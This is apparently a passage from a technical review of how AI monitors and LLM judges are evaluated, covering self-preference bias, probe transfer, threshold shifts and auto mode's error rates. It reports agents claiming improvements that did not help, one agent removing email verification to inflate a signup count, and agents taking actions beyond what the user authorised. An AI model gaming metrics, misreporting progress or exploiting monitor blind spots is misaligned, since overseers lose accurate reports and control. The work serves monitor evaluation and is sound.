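Khullar and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches, using the same two formats that present a patch as the rater's own work. Its AUROC was 0.99 in both. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the format makes no difference, and might then ask for a rating at the end of the agent's own conversation, which takes less compute because the model has already processed the trajectory. A threshold chosen from those off-policy scores would also be wrong in deployment, where the monitor's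 scores are inflated.

The 0.99 and the 0.89 come from different monitors, so part of the gap could reflect a difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-5 also reached 0.99 on its own patches in a fresh context. In a larger comparison, the models rated one another's patches as well as their own, and the inflation appeared mainly when a model rated its own. There is therefore good evidence that fixed examples can hide the bias, but the size of the effect for any other monitor is uncertain.

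The bias also appeared in an off-policy test. Ratings changed noticeably with the format in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios that the models hadn't generated, such as phishing emails and fake malware warnings. But on essays they hadn't written, seven of ten models were harsher on average when the essay was presented as their own. An off-policy test can therefore detect the bias, understate it or even reverse its sign.

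To measure the bias properly, an evaluator has to let the agent act, label its actions, and then ask for ratings both in the format planned for deployment and in a fresh context. Every new version of the agent needs new labels. The evaluator also needs enough bad actions, and a well-behaved agent rarely produces them. Khullar and colleagues had to plant instructions to get insecure patches, and they acknowledge that their tasks were simple and that they had little chance to study naturally occurring severe misbehaviour. Their study doesn't show how large the bias is after hours of work on one task.

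### Is it bias, or a good answer and a hard question?

A model can appear to show self-preference for two reasons other than favouritism. Its own answer may be better, or the question may be too hard for it to judge well, so that it picks its own wrong answer about as often as it would pick anyone else's.

Chae and colleagues found a clear example of the first problem. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and all other selections 3.79, the largest gap of any judge, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. They found no self-preference in the average scores after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and leaving out two judges whose ratings varied little (at least 81% fell on two adjacent scores).

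Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, control for quality with a "gold" verdict, the majority vote of three other language models. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the gold verdicts give those answers)

Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself when it compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. It preferred its own 52.3% of the time, but its win rate under the gold verdicts was 54.5%. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen a win rate of only 50.0%, so Qwen would look biased toward itself if its verdicts were compared only with Llama's.

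Much larger biases remained in small models after this correction. The DBG score was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion, each compared with Llama-3.1-70B. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased judges.

But a judge that picked answers at random could produce the same pattern. Suppose the gold verdicts prefer a tiny model's answers 5% of the time, and the tiny model picks at random because it can't tell which answer is better. It will choose its own answers 50% of the time and have a DBG score of 45 points without favouring itself. As models grow, the gold verdicts prefer their answers more often, so the score of a judge that picks at random falls towards zero.

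The gold verdicts also have errors. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with the humans' 63%. That 3-point difference is larger than a bias of 2.1 points.

### A baseline for hard questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for the second objection. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and have the judge compare its wrong answer with a better one from a reference model. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. If the judge is merely confused, it should vote for either wrong answer about equally often. Self-preference is the excess:

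average of [ P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for the other model's wrong answer) ]

They applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and individual judges varied widely.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions |
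|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, and a reduction exceeds 100% whenever a judge votes for its own wrong answers less often than for others'. On the mathematics questions, for example, the average reduction was almost 99%, but seven of the eleven judges had negative values that helped to offset the 20 points left for Qwen 2.5 72B. The average therefore doesn't justify discounting any particular judge's self-preference by nine-tenths. (The figure for Qwen is itself uncertain, since it comes from 20 questions.)

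The baseline also has weaknesses. One wrong answer can be much more persuasive than another, although Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. On open-ended tasks, language models determine whether an answer is inferior. And if some substitute answers come from models in the judge's own family, the baseline would subtract any preference for that family along with the effect of difficulty.

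The bias that remains after the correction tends to be larger in more capable models, contrary to the trend that Chen and colleagues reported. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also find that capable models are not reliably less biased. They studied 20 models and compared only answers that two other language models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They also excluded judges that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of easy cases, to remove those choosing almost at random. Human experts and the automatic method agreed on whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. Still, two different controls for ability gave similar results, so a developer shouldn't assume that a stronger model will judge itself more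 fairly.

Neither objection explains the results of Khullar and colleagues, because they compared the same model's ratings of the same patch across formats. The quality of the patch and the difficulty of judging it therefore didn't change. A format that makes any rater more generous wouldn't explain the results either, because the inflation was smaller for other models' patches.

A model may approve its own bad work because it favours its own output or because it can't distinguish good work from bad. For the operator, the damage is the same either way, but the remedies differ. A different judge of equal ability should help with favouritism, while poor judgement calls for a better judge or more information.

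### When the judge is a relative

If the judge is a different model from the same family, it isn't judging its own work, but some of the preference remains. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers to 194 prompts, with no judge assessing its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues first show that such a comparison can easily mislead. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of its support when it compared them with answers from other families. Each judge's percentages for the four families add up to 200% by design, so the other three families averaged 46%. This 16-point gap overstates the judge's favouritism, because the other judges also favoured Qwen's answers, giving them 54% on average. The right comparison is between different judges' support for the same answers, which differs by 8 points. The next table gives both measures for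 each family, rounded to whole points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 6 points | 8 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 0 points | 8 points |

The naive measure of bias mostly reflected the quality of the answers (correlation 0.95). It missed Yi's bias completely because Yi's answers were the weakest. The corrected average bias is 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the bias, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

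Familiarity may be part of the explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and on average the judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave a token from another family's answer. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with that idea. When they had another model rewrite both answers in one style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

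Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which cancels the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them. They used only older open models and chat responses, so the effects may be larger or smaller when current models judge agents' actions.

### Agents that grade their own progress

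An error in self-judgment can grow when an agent works in a loop, because each accepted mistake becomes the starting point for the next change. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a small website and asked it to get more visitors to sign up. A separate program simulated the visitors and calculated signups from features such as page length and the number of steps in the form. The agent could not see the results.

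The agent proposed one change in each of six cycles, and one of three gates decided whether to keep it. The self-verdict gate accepted any change that came with a rationale. Another gate used a stronger model, instructed to reject changes without good evidence, which read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The external gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. Park and Choi ran each version three times, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

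| Gate | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest signups reached | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them signups stayed the same or fell. In one run, the self-verdict gate accepted six changes. The first three raised signups from 33 to 104 by shortening the form and making the page clearer. The next three added features such as a testimonial, which sounded sensible but reduced signups to 91.

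The stronger model did only a little better. Its published rates imply that it accepted 5 of 8 real improvements and 4 of 10 changes that didn't help. The 44% in the table is therefore 4 of the 9 changes it accepted, with a Wilson interval from 19% to 73%. Accepting 9 of the 18 changes at random would include at least 5 real improvements about a third of the time.

Park and Choi attribute the failures to missing information. They tested this with a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email field. On this task, the stronger model accepted no unhelpful changes. The self-verdict gate still accepted them half of the time, but it relied on the agent's account of its own work without requiring any checks, which is cruder than asking the agent to review that work carefully.

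The external gate's benefit seems to come from its decisions to accept or reject changes. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether the gate had accepted each change, and withheld the signup figures, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. But the study is too small to rank the gates by final signups. The external gate's three runs ended at 130, 117 and 92, and the 95% interval for their mean, about 65 to 161, includes the averages for both other gates. Park and Choi call the work a pilot, with one agent model and simulated visitors whose preferences they set.

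### What the remedies leave unsolved

Moving the action to a fresh context is the simplest remedy for self-attribution bias. With this change, GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.99 on its own patches, and the only extra computation is for reading the material again. But a fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a model writes an insecure database query because it doesn't know the query is insecure, it will probably approve the query in any format. The security test by Khullar and colleagues doesn't measure this problem, because the flaws it used came from planted instructions rather than the models' own ignorance.

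A model may also still favor its own text in a fresh context, because that text can still be familiar to it. Yang and colleagues reduced this self-preference by an average of 31.5% when they had judges compare answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict. Asking a judge to reason before it votes is less dependable, since Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in Qwen models.

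A judge from a different model family avoids the bias toward models in its own family that Awuni and colleagues measured. But it can still share errors common to all language models, as reference labels can, and it may be a worse judge overall. An independent judge also doesn't help when the evidence is missing. In Park and Choi's experiment, the stronger model had every file, but the files didn't show how visitors would respond.

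Executable checks avoid this problem by measuring the result directly, for example by running a project's tests or counting signups. They work only where a program can measure success. No software test can determine whether an agent had permission to forward a document, because that depends on what its user wanted. A check can also reward the wrong thing. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the agent removed the step that verified visitors' email addresses. This improved the measured signup count, but the stronger model rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified signups.

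## Does a monitor that works on its development tasks work elsewhere?

Even if an executable check supplies every label, a monitor's score measures its performance only on the cases in the test. Developers usually take those cases from the tasks, agents and tools they used to build the monitor, then deploy the monitor on different ones. How well the score predicts performance in deployment depends on what was new to the monitor during the test.

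### A ladder of held-out tests

The table runs roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

| What is new in the test | What a good score supports | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from known runs | The monitor can fill in missing labels in runs it has partly seen | Nothing new |
| Runs of known tasks | It works when the same agent repeats the development tasks | A run |
| Tasks | It works on other tasks of the same type | A task |
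| Agent models | It still works after a change of model | A model |
| Environments | It works with other tools, formats and software | An environment |
| Kinds of failure | It catches faults that nobody put in its training data | A kind of failure |
| Later traffic | It works in this deployment, until the traffic changes | A period of traffic |

The sample size usually gets smaller further down the table. A test with 5,000 steps from three environments has a sample size of three for any claim about new environments, because steps from the same environment tend to succeed or fail together.

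A test can also be demanding in one respect and easy in another. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor that watches an agent attempt a benchmark task and stops the run once success or failure seems nearly certain. It is meant to save money on evaluations, but like a monitor it reads a trajectory and acts when a score passes a threshold. The researchers collected more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks and tested the predictor on each agent after training it on the others.

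One of the benchmarks, TerminalBench, has 89 command-line tasks. Each agent is a language model paired with a scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. Shi and colleagues ran one test with the agent's model removed from all the training data and another with its scaffold removed. If they had left out only that one pairing, the training data could still have included both the model and the scaffold in other pairings. These are the results at a threshold of 0.85.

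| | Unseen model | Unseen scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of success that were right | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Predictions of failure that were right | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Runs stopped as failures | 26.8% | 11.2% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a new scaffold is harder to handle than a new model. They report that the precision of success predictions fell from 82.7% to 69.0%, but those figures come from different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.90 for both, precision falls only to 77.0%. Predictions of failure stayed accurate with an unseen scaffold, but the predictor made fewer than half as many of them. Holding out a scaffold may also remove more training data than holding out a model, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the difference.

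The training data included other agents' attempts at every task in these tests. The results support using the predictor for new agents on an old benchmark, as Shi and colleagues intend, but they provide little evidence about how well it would work on new tasks.

### Steps from one run on both sides of a split

Developers often divide their labelled steps at random into a training set and a test set. Suppose an agent runs once on each of 20 tasks and takes ten steps per run. Seven steps are bad in each of the ten hard tasks and one is bad in each of the ten easy tasks, for a total of 80 bad steps and 120 harmless ones.

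After a random split, nearly every task has steps in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then learn to recognise each task from its wording and give all of that task's steps a high score if the task is hard and a low one if it is easy, without learning what makes a step bad. For simplicity, we can calculate this classifier's AUROC on the full set of steps, which has the same mix as a typical test set.

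| | Bad steps | Harmless steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks (high score) | 70 | 30 |
| Easy tasks (low score) | 10 | 90 |

There are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of one bad and one harmless step. The bad step scores higher in 70 × 90 = 6,300 of them and ties in 70 × 30 + 10 × 90 = 3,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81. On new tasks, the classifier has nothing to recognise, so its AUROC is 0.5.

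The remedy is to put all the steps from a task on the same side of the split. The same applies to conversations. Checkervarty made sure that his development and evaluation sets shared no conversations or opening messages.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss in published datasets. Gao examined a dataset for predicting whether a model would refuse a request, and found that 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set were also in the training set. The overlap made little difference in this case. When the probe was tested on only the 762 unseen requests, its AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.942 and its recall at the stricter of two thresholds fell from 72% to 71%. But a reader can't know whether overlap has inflated a score until someone removes the repeated cases and tests again.

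### When the monitor learns the source

Splitting the data correctly doesn't help if all of it shares a quirk. In any one dataset, bad cases may differ from harmless ones in topic, length or vocabulary, and a classifier will use whichever difference works best. In a new setting, bad cases may lack the feature the classifier relied on, or harmless cases may share it.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training data. Its early examples relied too much on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so the researchers changed how they generated the data and filtered out examples whose wording made the label obvious. The finished probe still relied partly on such words. It gave a high score to a message about collecting a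 food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but a low score when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It had learned more than vocabulary, though, since it did much better on outside data than a classifier that used only word statistics.

A tool-use probe's score can transfer badly to a new dataset. *Beyond the Black Box* trained probes on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling data, then tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) without retraining them or changing the threshold. One probe, tested on two open models, classifies the agent's next tool call as low, medium or high risk.

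| Share of risk verdicts that were right | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from Nemotron | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Always answering "low" on Nemotron | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| BFCL | 46.6% | 43.7% |

The middle row, calculated from the published counts, shows that the Nemotron result was weaker than it looked. Most tool calls in that test are low-risk, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right almost as often as the probe. The probe did have some skill, since it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls on GPT-OSS.

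Keywords in the tools' names determined the risk labels in Nemotron, and several of the probe's most influential features respond to passwords and logins. On BFCL, high risk can mean something else, such as placing a trade. In one BFCL trading episode, the probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including a simple lookup of account information. BFCL's tools had to be mapped onto the risk scheme with hand-written rules, so part of the fall could come from a change in what "risk" means. Either way, an operator who installed this probe in a new system would get wrong answers more than half the time.

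The second probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool at all. On GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 75.3% on Nemotron to 87.7% on BFCL. However, the published rates imply that about 88% of the BFCL steps needed a tool, compared with 52% in Nemotron, so always answering "tool needed" would have done just as well on BFCL. It would also have beaten the Gemma version of the probe, which was right 77.7% of the time. When base rates differ between datasets, accuracy can't show whether a monitor transfers, so recall and the false-positive rate need to be reported separately.

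Evaluators can also build test cases in which a quirk is useless to the monitor. In three of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies, each user message appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that responds only to the topic of the message gives both replies the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

### The same ranking at the wrong threshold

A monitor can still tell bad cases from harmless ones in a new setting but fail because its scores there are all higher or lower than before. AUROC doesn't reflect this shift because it only compares the test cases' scores with one another.

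Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for bad actions follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 1.645, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. In a new setting, every score shifts by the same amount, but the threshold stays at 1.645.

| Change in every score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
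|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 1.6% | 44% |
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| +0.5 | 0.92 | 13% | 80% |
| +1.0 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |

If the monitor's scores shift up by half a standard deviation, false alarms increase by a factor of about 2.5. An equal shift down is worse in one way, because the monitor misses more than half of the bad actions while the operator sees fewer alarms and may think the agent is behaving well.

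Something similar happened in Gao's test on planted instructions, where thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced nearly twice that. One probe falsely flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases. Gao calculates that if the new tasks had resembled the 100 he used to set the threshold, a false alarm rate that high would have occurred in fewer than 2 of 1,000 tests. The shift was therefore almost certainly real, even though both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark.

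An average rate can hide a shift that affects only some tasks. At the stricter threshold, one of Gao's monitors raised false alarms on only 2.7% of harmless cases, but both false alarms came from tasks involving Slack, the workplace chat service, where the rate was 14%. Two is a very small count, but a team whose agent worked mainly in Slack would have had good reason to ignore the average.

Length is a common cause of shifted scores. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed badly when moved from short inputs to long ones. Dilution may be one reason. A suspicious request of 50 tokens makes up half of a 100-token input but only 1% of a 5,000-token one, so a probe that averages over all tokens will score the longer input much lower. A probe that takes the highest score of any token can instead score a long harmless input too high, because more tokens give more chances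 for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues solved much of the length problem with new designs, but good performance across other changes also required varied training data.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and tool calls, and found an average AUROC above 0.91. But the share of conversations at a given probe score that were actually high-stakes varied between datasets, so a fixed threshold would have performed differently on each. Averaging the datasets' AUROCs hides this. If one dataset had the unshifted scores in the table and another had scores two points higher throughout, each would have an AUROC of 0.92, but pooling their cases would give an AUROC of about 0.84.

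The best probe also caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Researchers normally calculate such a figure by finding the threshold at which 1% of the test's own harmless cases raise an alarm. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic, so even catching 43% depends on choosing one that fits the new data. The figure isn't useful when a test has few harmless cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits it for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases, where a single false alarm already puts the rate above 1%.

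A shifted threshold is the easiest of these failures to repair. The operator can reset it using only harmless cases from the new setting. In the invented example, this would restore the original 5% and 64% exactly. In practice, recall may have changed too, and measuring it requires bad cases from the new setting.

### Failures of a new kind

Resetting the threshold won't help a monitor that can't recognise the new failures. Checkervarty's October 2026 study suggests that how much a monitor learns about one kind of failure from examples of another depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

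He trained probes for three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. He trained them on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations in total. Each evaluation set represents one kind of case. For instruction-following, the six kinds include refusing for no good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, and repeating an old answer after the user has provided new information.

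Checkervarty estimated how many training examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual improvement on each target. The median was 22 for the first two targets and 164 for instruction-following. When the probe was trained only on the kind of case it would be tested on, the number was about 7 for the first two targets and 11 for instruction-following. This suggests that no single kind of case was especially hard to learn, and that instruction-following needed more examples mostly because its kinds of cases had little in common.

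He measured this overlap by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others, once with generated conversations and once with what he calls real examples, which come from the same sources as the evaluation sets.

| Target | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

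A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation also detects most other kinds. Probes generalise less well across instruction-following failures, where one trained on a single kind of failure does little better than chance on other kinds when the examples are real. Test results for known kinds of failure would therefore be a poor guide to how well such a probe detects new ones.

Checkervarty turns the overlap into a rule for planning training data. If a target has *K* kinds and the AUROC on other kinds is *T*, then a mixed training set must be larger than a set of one kind alone by a factor of roughly

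R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

When the kinds overlap completely, T and R are both 1. When they have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so each kind needs its own full set of examples. For the generated instruction data, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the rule gives a factor of 3, while the measured factor was about 5. On real examples, the rule was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 evaluation sets, which is accurate enough for a first estimate of how many examples to collect.

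The study has limits for anyone who monitors agents. It uses conversations, and only one evaluation set involves tool calls. That set had the lowest score of the four for high-stakes situations, at 0.82 compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the others, even when the prompt for generating the training conversations described the kinds of case in the test. Checkervarty also chose when to stop training each probe by checking it on a development set with the same sources as the test, so even a probe trained without a certain kind of case benefited a little from examples of it.

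A few examples from a new setting can greatly improve a monitor's performance there. When McKenzie and colleagues added 32 labelled conversations from the datasets they would test on, their probes improved significantly, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Because those datasets were no longer new to the probes, the improved scores show how much a developer can gain by adapting a monitor to a known setting, but not how well the monitor would work in the next unfamiliar one.

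### Choosing on the test set

A test set stops being new once a developer uses it to make choices. When a developer tries several prompts, layers or thresholds and keeps the one with the best test score, that option looks best partly because of luck on those particular cases. Khan and Khan's choice of the best of four layers has the same effect.

Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 50 bad cases, and every prompt has a true recall of 80%. The standard error of each measured recall is 5.7 points. If the prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten will have a measured recall of about 86% on average. With 500 bad cases, it would be about 82%. Repeatedly reading the missed cases, editing the prompt and rerunning the test inflates measured recall in the same way, though the developer may not think of this as tuning and usually nobody counts the attempts.

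Thresholds are even easier to fit to the test cases. If a developer moves the threshold until 5% of the harmless test cases raise an alarm, the measured false-positive rate will be 5%, whatever the rate is on other data.

Shi and colleagues chose thresholds in this way, though their tests were otherwise careful. For each test, they recommend the lowest threshold at which stopping runs early changed an agent's measured success rate by no more than about 2 percentage points on average. They chose it using the results on held-out agents, then reported that the change stayed within 2.1 points, which the selection rule nearly guarantees. They also published the results for every threshold, so a reader can check how a single one would have done. With a threshold of 0.90 in every test, the average change ranges from 0.8 to 2.3 points, so the finding about accuracy still holds. The savings are less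 predictable, ranging from 7% to 43% of the agent's steps.

Gao gives an example of a promising design choice that didn't hold up. On the refusal data, he trained a version of the probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. A developer who selected monitors by AUROC would have rejected it. But Gao had already seen the test results when he tried this version, so he treats it as exploratory. A separate version for a 5% false-alarm limit, whose design he fixed in advance, lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

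The usual protection is to test the monitor on a third set of cases, separate from those used for training and development. McKenzie and colleagues chose which layer to probe by cross-validation on their training data, chose the probe's design on development sets, and only then used the test sets. Another design scored slightly higher on the test sets, but they kept the one they had chosen.

Four of their six datasets supplied both development and test cases, so only the other two were entirely new sources. On one of these, which contained prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every language-model monitor except the largest. On the other, which contained posts about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors, and the researchers don't know why. These opposite results don't give a firm basis for predicting how the probes would do on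 another new source.

### Synthetic failures as test cases

Natural test data would avoid many of these problems, but serious failures are too rare to collect in large numbers. A language model can write hundreds of failures in a few hours, and the type and location of each one are known. Researchers can also make pairs of examples that differ only in the fault, and such pairs almost never occur naturally. For rare and dangerous failures, a synthetic test is often the only one large enough to give a useful confidence interval.

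Generated failures share something with natural ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on text from GPT-4o, and the probes still ranked conversations from other sources well by their stakes. But GPT-4o also labelled those conversations, and the researchers removed the ones whose stakes it found ambiguous. Real traffic includes ambiguous cases, so the probes would probably do worse on it.

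In Checkervarty's results, probes trained on real examples of one kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on test cases of that kind. Probes trained on generated examples reached only 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. For instruction-following, training on 590 generated conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.71 when the language models that wrote them received only a general description of the target. The average rose to 0.84 when the models received a description of the kinds of conversation in the test.

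Checkervarty's transfer results give a more direct reason to be cautious about synthetic tests. For instruction-following, a probe trained on one kind of generated case had an AUROC of 0.80 on other generated kinds, but the corresponding figure with real cases was 0.59. A developer who used only generated data would have concluded that the probe could handle new kinds of failure fairly well. Some of his real examples also contain constructed parts, such as refusals written from a template, so natural traffic could give a different figure.

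A developer who relies on synthetic failures therefore has to show that they resemble real ones in the ways that matter to the monitor. Even a few confirmed incidents can reveal that a test set is very unrealistic. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of 500 synthetic failures but only four of eight real ones. If its recall on real failures were also 95%, it would miss four or more of the eight only about once in 2,700 tests, so the synthetic cases must be easier. If it caught seven of the eight, the two results would be compatible, but the Wilson interval for real failures would still run from 53% to 98%, which is too wide to confirm that the test set is realistic enough to support the 95% figure.

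## What do the published figures for monitors in use establish?

Some companies publish error rates for monitors they already rely on. The most detailed figures are for auto mode, the blocking monitor in Claude Code, which Anthropic and outside researchers have tested. Much less is public about the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic use to review their internal agents' work after the fact.

### Auto mode's three test sets

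In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for auto mode's two-stage classifier on three sets of actions. The table shows Wilson intervals calculated from the published rates.

| Test set | Actions | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
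| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4% to 7% |

The false-positive rate may be less precise than a sample of 10,000 calls suggests, because calls from the same session are not independent and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the calls came from. It also doesn't say whether the sample includes calls that auto mode's fixed rules allow without running the classifier. If half were such calls, the classifier would have blocked 0.8% of the calls it evaluated.

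The 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about one in eleven to nearly one in three. Even that range is probably too favourable. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test measures recall only on actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first stage on this set and used it to compare options for what the classifier should see. It rejected a version that missed fewer actions, because that version blocked things users had plainly asked for, so the bias from reusing the set may be small. Measuring that bias would require new cases.

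The first stage, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. That doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the filter, but it doesn't say so. If the 17% is also an average, the count of 9 is approximate. The interval would stay about as wide, but readers can't check a rate without knowing how it was calculated.

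The two stages' rates also show that the slower second check cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged, too.

The synthetic set is nearly 20 times as large as the set of 52 real overeager actions, but its miss rate of 5.7% can't be used as an estimate for real ones. The classifier missed nine of the 52. If its true miss rate on real overeager actions were also 5.7%, it would miss that many or more only about once in 400 tests. The synthetic cases must therefore be easier for it, at least compared with the real actions that employees noticed.

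Self-judging is a smaller problem here. The classifier was a Claude model checking another Claude model's actions, so the two may share mistakes. But the classifier ran separately from the agent, and some of the labels came from refusals by employees, who can catch mistakes that the two models share.

Anthropic also examined each miss. In most, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action.

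### A test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a miss rate of 81%. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance task, such as cancelling computing jobs or restarting services. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the exact targets, the extent of the change or the level of risk underspecified. For each prompt, they specified what the agent was authorised to change. The agent then attempted 253 actions that would change something.

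| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Allowed by fixed rules | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The 81% is for the whole system, including actions the classifier never saw. Anthropic's 17% is for the classifier alone, so the 70% in the first row is the closer comparison. The Wilson interval for that 70% is 60% to 79%, still far above Anthropic's 9% to 30%.

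Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together, and they treat the difference from Anthropic's figure as evidence that results depend on the workload, not that Anthropic's measurement was flawed. Their own result also depends on the mix of tasks. Tasks that involved clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, the published rates imply a miss rate of 37 out of 58, or 64%.

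The labels differ too. Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to label the actions, and a human annotator agreed with it on 44 of 50. They report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but this corrects only errors found in the 50 labels the annotator checked. If Opus was wrong as often on the rest, about 30 of the 253 labels are wrong. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that Opus had counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. The classifier is also a Claude model, but any errors it shared with Opus would tend to make it look better, so they can't explain its poor result.

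The false-positive rates, 32% and 0.4%, differ for similar reasons. Also, when auto mode blocked a legitimate command, the agent often tried again, and each blocked retry counted as another false alarm. Ji and colleagues accounted for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, but the retries still affect the rate itself.

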